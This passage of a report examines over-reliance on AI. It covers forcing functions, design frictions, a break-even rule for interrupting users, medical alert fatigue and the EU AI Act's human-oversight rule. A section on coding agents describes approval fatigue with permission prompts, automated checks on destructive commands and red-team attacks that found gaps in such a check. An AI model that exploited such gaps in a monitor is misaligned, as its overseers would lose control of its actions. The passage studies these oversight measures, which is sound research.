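People who answered the assistant's questions reviewed even its correct answers more quickly than people who hadn't. They also felt less need to double-check the assistant (5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.7) and felt more strongly that it understood what mattered to them, but their trust in it was no higher. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once the assistant has asked about part of a task and used the reply, people treat that part as settled.

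That could explain why they overlooked more errors in the parts the assistant had asked about. But Zheng and colleagues point out that these parts followed people's preferences and may have appealed to them more. The experiment can't separate that appeal from the effect of the questions.

At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked people whether they had noticed it. The replies, from both groups together, are a warning for anyone designing an interruption:

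| What people said afterwards | Accepted the faulty paragraph |
|---|---|
| Noticed the error | 24% |
| Suspected something but didn't know what | 90% |
| Noticed nothing | 92% |

A vague suspicion made almost no difference. Some people may have remembered being suspicious only after hearing about the error, which would make suspicion look less useful than it was. Even so, an interruption that makes people uneasy without helping them find the problem may change very little. Even finding the problem isn't always enough, since a quarter of the time people kept a paragraph although they said they had noticed its error.

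Zheng and colleagues propose a question after the answer instead, such as a request to compare a proposed schedule with the user's requirements. They didn't test this, but they cite a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues in which people judged flawed claims better when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions. Those questions were about the claim being judged, unlike the ones about preferences.

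### Six ways to make a chatbot harder to use

Forcing functions are one kind of design friction, which is any effort, delay or restriction that a designer adds on purpose. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction on 24 participants. Each wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power and genetic modification, one with each of the six frictions, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with no AI. All the chatbots used GPT-4o. Afterwards, participants did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory, then tried to recall what they had written and to recognise a sentence of their own among three others.

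The table shows how much each friction raised people's sense of owning their text, which averaged 2.0 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot, and whether it significantly improved memory:

| Friction | Rise in ownership | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 | Yes | No |
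| Replies are one sentence long | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Replies disappear every 15 seconds until the user slides a timer | 1.21 | Yes | No |
| The user drafts a reply before the chatbot gives its own | 1.04 | No | No |
| Replies are blurred unless the user holds down four keys | 1.00 | Yes | No |

People took about three minutes to write with the ordinary chatbot. All six frictions increased their workload and the time they needed, and the minimum prompt length added the most time, about three and a half minutes. On average, writing with any of the frictions also took longer than writing without AI, and people who wrote alone felt the strongest ownership of their text and remembered it best.

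The study didn't test whether people caught errors. The researchers planted none, and an opinion about nuclear power can't be marked right or wrong. People who read carefully may feel more ownership of a paragraph and remember it better, but someone can feel that a paragraph is their own, remember it, and still have copied a false claim from the chatbot. With 24 participants and many comparisons, the study could also have missed some real effects on memory.

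Some participants worked around the frictions. One met the minimum prompt length by typing strings of single letters, and another by pasting in the chatbot's earlier replies. People who had to hold down keys or slide a timer asked for shorter answers they could read before the text vanished. One was thinking about the "sudden loss of info" instead of their argument. Another gave up on the chatbot: "I just wrote it myself." This raised their sense of ownership, but not because they had examined what the chatbot wrote.

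The one-sentence limit produced more useful workarounds. People asked for a thesis, then a claim, then some evidence, and assembled the paragraph themselves, so they at least had to decide where to put each sentence, including any that were wrong. They sent about six messages on average, compared with two to the ordinary chatbot.

The friction that made people draft a reply first, which is close to Buçinca and colleagues' answer-first design, was the only one that didn't significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest this was because the chatbot then gave people polished text that they could adopt whole. An answer-first rule makes people think before the output arrives, but it doesn't make them read the output afterwards.

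The same friction could help one person and hinder another. Some participants liked a chatbot that only asked questions, because it gave them directions to think in. Another had already chosen a position and wanted facts to support it, so the questions got in the way. Several people wanted to switch such restrictions on and off. OpenAI introduced something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which takes people through a problem in steps. An optional restriction will probably annoy fewer people, but those who most need it may be the least likely to turn it on.

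A gentler approach is to show people how much of the AI's text they reuse. For *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) built a writing tool that shows people how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion as they type. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused. But a high similarity score doesn't indicate an error, since copying a correct sentence raises the score as much as copying a false one.

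### Effort that reaches the answer

Chen and Gero call friction productive when it directs effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the model's output. They discarded several early designs that failed this test, including replies in randomly capitalised letters and text that shook on the screen. Friction meant to reduce over-reliance should meet a stricter test and lead people to look for mistakes in the output. People can work hard on the task and reason well about their own wishes, as Zheng and colleagues' participants did, without checking the output for mistakes.

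One test of the stricter requirement is whether a person could get past the interruption without examining the output or the evidence for it. Anyone can hold down four keys or pad a prompt with stray letters without examining either. Such measures only obstruct, and if they reduce over-reliance, it is probably because people use the model less. Questions about preferences don't obstruct in this way, but they make people think about what they want before there is an output to examine.

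A wait and a forced first answer fall somewhere in between. Both give people a reason to study the evidence, and studying the photograph of the meal helped. But people can still stare into space for 30 seconds or guess. Both methods should also help less when people have nothing to study. A student who has no idea of the answer to a physics question won't find it by waiting, and a forced guess won't help them judge the model's reply.

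Questions about a specific step of the output come closest to meeting the requirement, because a person has to read at least part of a plan to say what it assumes. The person could still click an option at random, or might choose a sound step and never open the faulty one. A designer could reduce the risk of missing the faulty step by asking about the steps most likely to be wrong, but would need a way to identify them.

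The prompt in *Sensible AI* would go further because it invites a doctor to look at patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses, which is evidence the doctor didn't have. None of these experiments tested that kind of interruption. Nor did any of them compare a wait, a forced first answer and a question about the output on the same task, so the order suggested here rests on comparisons between studies that also differed in many other ways. They also tested people for an hour or less, so they are weak evidence of how someone would respond to the same interruption every day.

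## When is slowing people down worth what it costs?

An interruption can make people reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones, so whether it improves their accuracy depends on how often the model is right.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a model is right with probability *p*. An interruption raises people's accuracy by *G* percentage points when the model is wrong and lowers it by *H* points when the model is right. Before counting the time it takes, the interruption improves accuracy only if:

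(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *H*

The interruption does as much good as harm when the model's accuracy, *p*, equals *G* / (*G* + *H*). If the model is more accurate than that, the interruption does more harm than good.

In the carbohydrate experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the forcing designs raised correct picks by 19 points when the AI was wrong (*G*) and lowered them by about 5 points when it was right (*H*). The second figure is inferred from the averages for all meals. These rough values put the break-even accuracy at 19/24, or about 0.79, slightly above the simulated AI's accuracy of 0.75.

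This illustration uses rounded averages and is not one of the paper's results. Rounding alone could put the break-even point anywhere from 0.75 to 0.84. The overall averages also have standard errors of about two points each, so the true loss on correct outputs could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

If the same gain and loss applied to other models, the interruption would have these effects:

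| Model's accuracy | Change in correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | +7.0 |
| 75% | +1.0 |
| 90% | −2.6 |
| 95% | −3.8 |
| 99% | −4.8 |

If a model is right 95% of the time, the interruption would help only if the loss on right outputs were below one point. At 99%, the loss would have to be below 0.2 points.

The case for interrupting people is weaker once waiting time is counted. With the 75% model, the interruption produces one more correct pick per 100 meals. If every interruption took 30 seconds, as it did in one of the three designs, people would wait a total of 50 minutes for each additional correct pick. A hospital might accept that delay to catch a tumour, but few people would accept it to choose a better meal.

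The gain and loss would probably change as models improved. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that a more capable model's errors are harder to detect because its outputs are more convincing. This would reduce the gain. But people may also pay less attention when using a better model, so interrupting them could help them catch more of the errors they would otherwise miss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI system reviewed résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The table could therefore overstate or understate the gain.

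### Alerts that doctors override

The rule also holds only if the hundredth interruption works as well as the first. The longest record of the effects of repetition comes from medical software, which may warn a doctor prescribing a drug that it could interact dangerously with another drug the patient takes. The alerts are about the doctor's decision rather than a model's output, but they too interrupt people many times a week.

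Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% between studies. An earlier analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%.

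Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often in a group of primary care practices, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Estimates of the inappropriate share range from 3.2% to over 90% in the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five of which looked at what happened to patients.

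The usual explanation for high override rates is "alert fatigue", a term that covers two ideas. People may be overloaded by the number of alerts and the work of finding the useful ones, or they may get used to an alert and stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both ideas with the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about a fifth of them. The clinician also received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none.

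The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. But acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time after they were introduced.

These comparisons between clinicians are observational, and those with more reminders may have differed in unrecorded ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% at first to about 35% after 36 weeks. If overload is the main problem, an interface could keep its interruptions effective by making fewer of them and not repeating any.

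### Permission prompts for coding agents

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, have produced a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. People stopped paying close attention to what they were approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

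Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't measure over-reliance. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan gives them more to judge than a single command does, though they may also reject a sound plan because they want something else.

To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

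The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for longer.

Many users disable the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have turned off permission checks in at least one session or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. The experienced users may have learned that the agent was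 reliable, or they may have become tired of clicking.

Developers have responded by asking users for approval less often. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex, 9,280 took place in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage an agent can do. The other 720 would once have required a person's approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of those seven, so it interrupted the user only three times. A user can examine each of three prompts, but will never see an action that the reviewer approved by mistake.

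### When the model is better than the person

A more basic objection is that thinking harder may not help people who are less accurate than the model. In the carbohydrate experiment, the AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals, while people who used it did so for only 56% or 57%, with or without a forcing design. They would have done much better by accepting every suggestion.

Other experiments have a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They looked for complementarity, which occurs when a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. In 2026, they repeated the analysis for generative AI, using results from 420 papers. The table gives the average difference in performance, measured in standard deviations:

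| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 analysis found that this depended on which was stronger. Adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, but when the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations.

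In one earlier study, people detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the same study, people identifying birds in photographs were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

These analyses don't compare people who deliberated with people who didn't, so they can't show that deliberation lowers accuracy. But in most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, people chose from a set of options and made the final decision. When people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone in those experiments, they must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. An interruption that led them to make more changes of the same quality would lower accuracy further, but one that led them to change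 different answers could raise it.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a larger shortfall than the 2024 analysis, but only 171 of its 1,955 results came from comparisons that included the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

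The newer analysis found better results when people and the AI divided the work. For instance, a person might handle the parts of a task that depend on talking to a patient and leave measuring a scan to the model. The analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but if it did, many people could be better off doing a different task than reviewing all of the model's work more carefully.

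### Reasons to interrupt people anyway

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose that a wrong answer from the model, if nobody corrects it, costs *k* times as much as a mistake the user makes by rejecting a right one. The interruption is then worthwhile when:

(1 − *p*) × *G* × *k* > *p* × *H*

With the gain and loss from the carbohydrate experiment, *k* would have to be more than 5 for slowing people down to be worthwhile when a model is right 95% of the time, and more than 26 when it is right 99% of the time. Accepting a command that deletes a company's customer records could easily do thousands of times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. For a model that recommends films, *k* would never be close to either threshold.

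Experts may also gain more from an interruption than people choosing ingredients online. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms with about 80% accuracy, but only 20–45% when a supposed AI system gave them a wrong suggestion. They already had the skill to correct many of these errors. An interruption that fully restored their accuracy would raise it by 35 to 60 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong, though no experiment here shows that an interruption can do this.

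A second reply to the objection is that conditions change. The rule uses the model's current accuracy, which may be lower than its accuracy in testing. A bank's model might be right 95% of the time before a new law takes effect and only 70% of the time afterwards. A person who still examines the cases could be the first to notice the drop.

There is less evidence than one might expect that interrupting people guards against changed conditions. *Confirmation bias* notes that in Liu, Lai and Tan's 2021 experiments, people working with the model did no better than the model alone, even on cases unlike its training data. Those participants had little information that the model lacked, whereas the child-welfare workers who caught many faulty scores in Allegheny County had more. Interrupting people for this purpose makes most sense when they have their own source of information.

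Accountability is a different kind of reason to slow people down. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that even highly capable systems will need human oversight for legal and social reasons. A patient may be entitled to a decision from a doctor who can explain it and answer for it, even if a model would be slightly more accurate. This is a reason to have a person decide, but it doesn't ensure that they will decide well. A programmer who approves every prompt by reflex can take the blame for a bad command but does nothing to prevent it.

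The last reason is that people who stop practising a skill may lose it. The same paper distinguishes narrow losses from broad ones. Someone who uses a calculator may become slower at mental arithmetic, but that skill is narrow and the calculator is reliable. A language model is less reliable and can replace reasoning, writing and judgment across many tasks. People who lost these abilities would also become worse at noticing the model's mistakes, which could make them depend on it even more.

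Nobody has measured how much of this loss an interruption would prevent. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues doesn't establish how working with AI affects skills over time, and the experiments on forced pauses lasted an hour or less. People can also keep their skills in use without being interrupted at every decision. A hospital could ask radiologists to read one scan in ten before seeing the model's result, and accept slightly lower accuracy on those scans so that they keep practicing.

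### Interrupting only some decisions

Selective friction interrupts people only when there is a particular reason to, such as high stakes or a likely error. Under the break-even rule, an interruption is worthwhile if the chance that the output is wrong is greater than *H* / (*G* + *H*). With the values from the carbohydrate experiment, this threshold is 5/24, or about 21%. If an error by the model is ten times as harmful as a mistake the user introduces, the threshold falls to about 2.6%.

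Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested friction that depended on the user's own ability. Their 100 participants first took a quiz with five questions each on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. They then answered 60 multiple-choice questions on the same topics, and could press a button to see a language model's answer. If someone in the friction group did better than the model on a topic, pressing the button brought up a second button and a message. The message asked whether they really wanted to see the model's answer, and gave the model's average score on the topic and an estimate of their own.

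People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their own accuracy didn't change significantly. They tended to rate the model's accuracy lower on every topic and their own higher. They also looked less often at its biology answers, although nobody had done well enough on the biology quiz to see the second button. A warning about the model's mathematics apparently made some people doubt its biology answers too.

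Collins and colleagues interpret the drop in clicks as reduced over-reliance, but the study doesn't establish this. People can look at the model's answer and reject it, and some participants said they clicked out of curiosity or to check their own answers. If people had been following a model that was weaker than they were, using it less should have made them more accurate.

Five questions are also too few to measure someone's ability. A person who would get 60% of such questions right in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four out of five. If the model was right 70% of the time, that score would wrongly make the person look better than the model and discourage them from using it.

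Other systems could use the likelihood of an error as the trigger, but this becomes harder as models improve. A detector that flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, like the more useful marks in the earlier example, would give these results:

| Model's accuracy | Flagged outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 24% |
| 99% | 6% |

With the 95% model, the error rate among flagged outputs is just above the 21% threshold. With the 99% model, it is far below the threshold, and interrupting people would lower their accuracy, so it would be worthwhile only if the errors it caught were unusually harmful. The detector is equally good in every row, but the more accurate model makes fewer errors for it to find.

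Deciding when to slow people down is harder with language models because they can't yet reliably estimate their own uncertainty, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* acknowledges. The paper still recommends friction at "critical decision points". But a system that chose those points by the model's confidence would miss errors the model made with high confidence, and so would a rule that gave people more time for low-confidence answers. People might also take the lack of an interruption as a sign that an answer is safe.

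High-stakes actions are often easier to detect than mistakes. Software can detect that a command would delete a database even when it can't determine whether the deletion is a mistake. Claude Code's automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission. Even with this check, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in active use themselves.

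The check can still miss things. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic improved the check, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary use, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often the check fails in practice.

If a system could detect every wrong answer, most interruptions would be unnecessary, because it could withhold those answers or try again. Slowing people down selectively is most useful when the system can detect that an output is risky but a person is more likely to work out what to do about it.

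### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, states that the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

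This duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in the law's list of high-risk uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

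The duty is also fairly weak. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a provider (the company that develops the system) only has to enable awareness of automation bias, not prevent it. A provider might argue that a permanent notice is enough, although the trial with medical students found no clear effect from a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias occurs in the organisation using the system, such as a hospital or government office, where workload and management also affect behaviour. That organisation must assign competent people to oversee the system, but the provider has the specific duty to enable awareness of automation bias. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that someone relied too much on an output usually requires knowing what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier propose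 that the technical standards for applying the law refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and the organisations using their systems be accountable.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring friction in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, however, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate.
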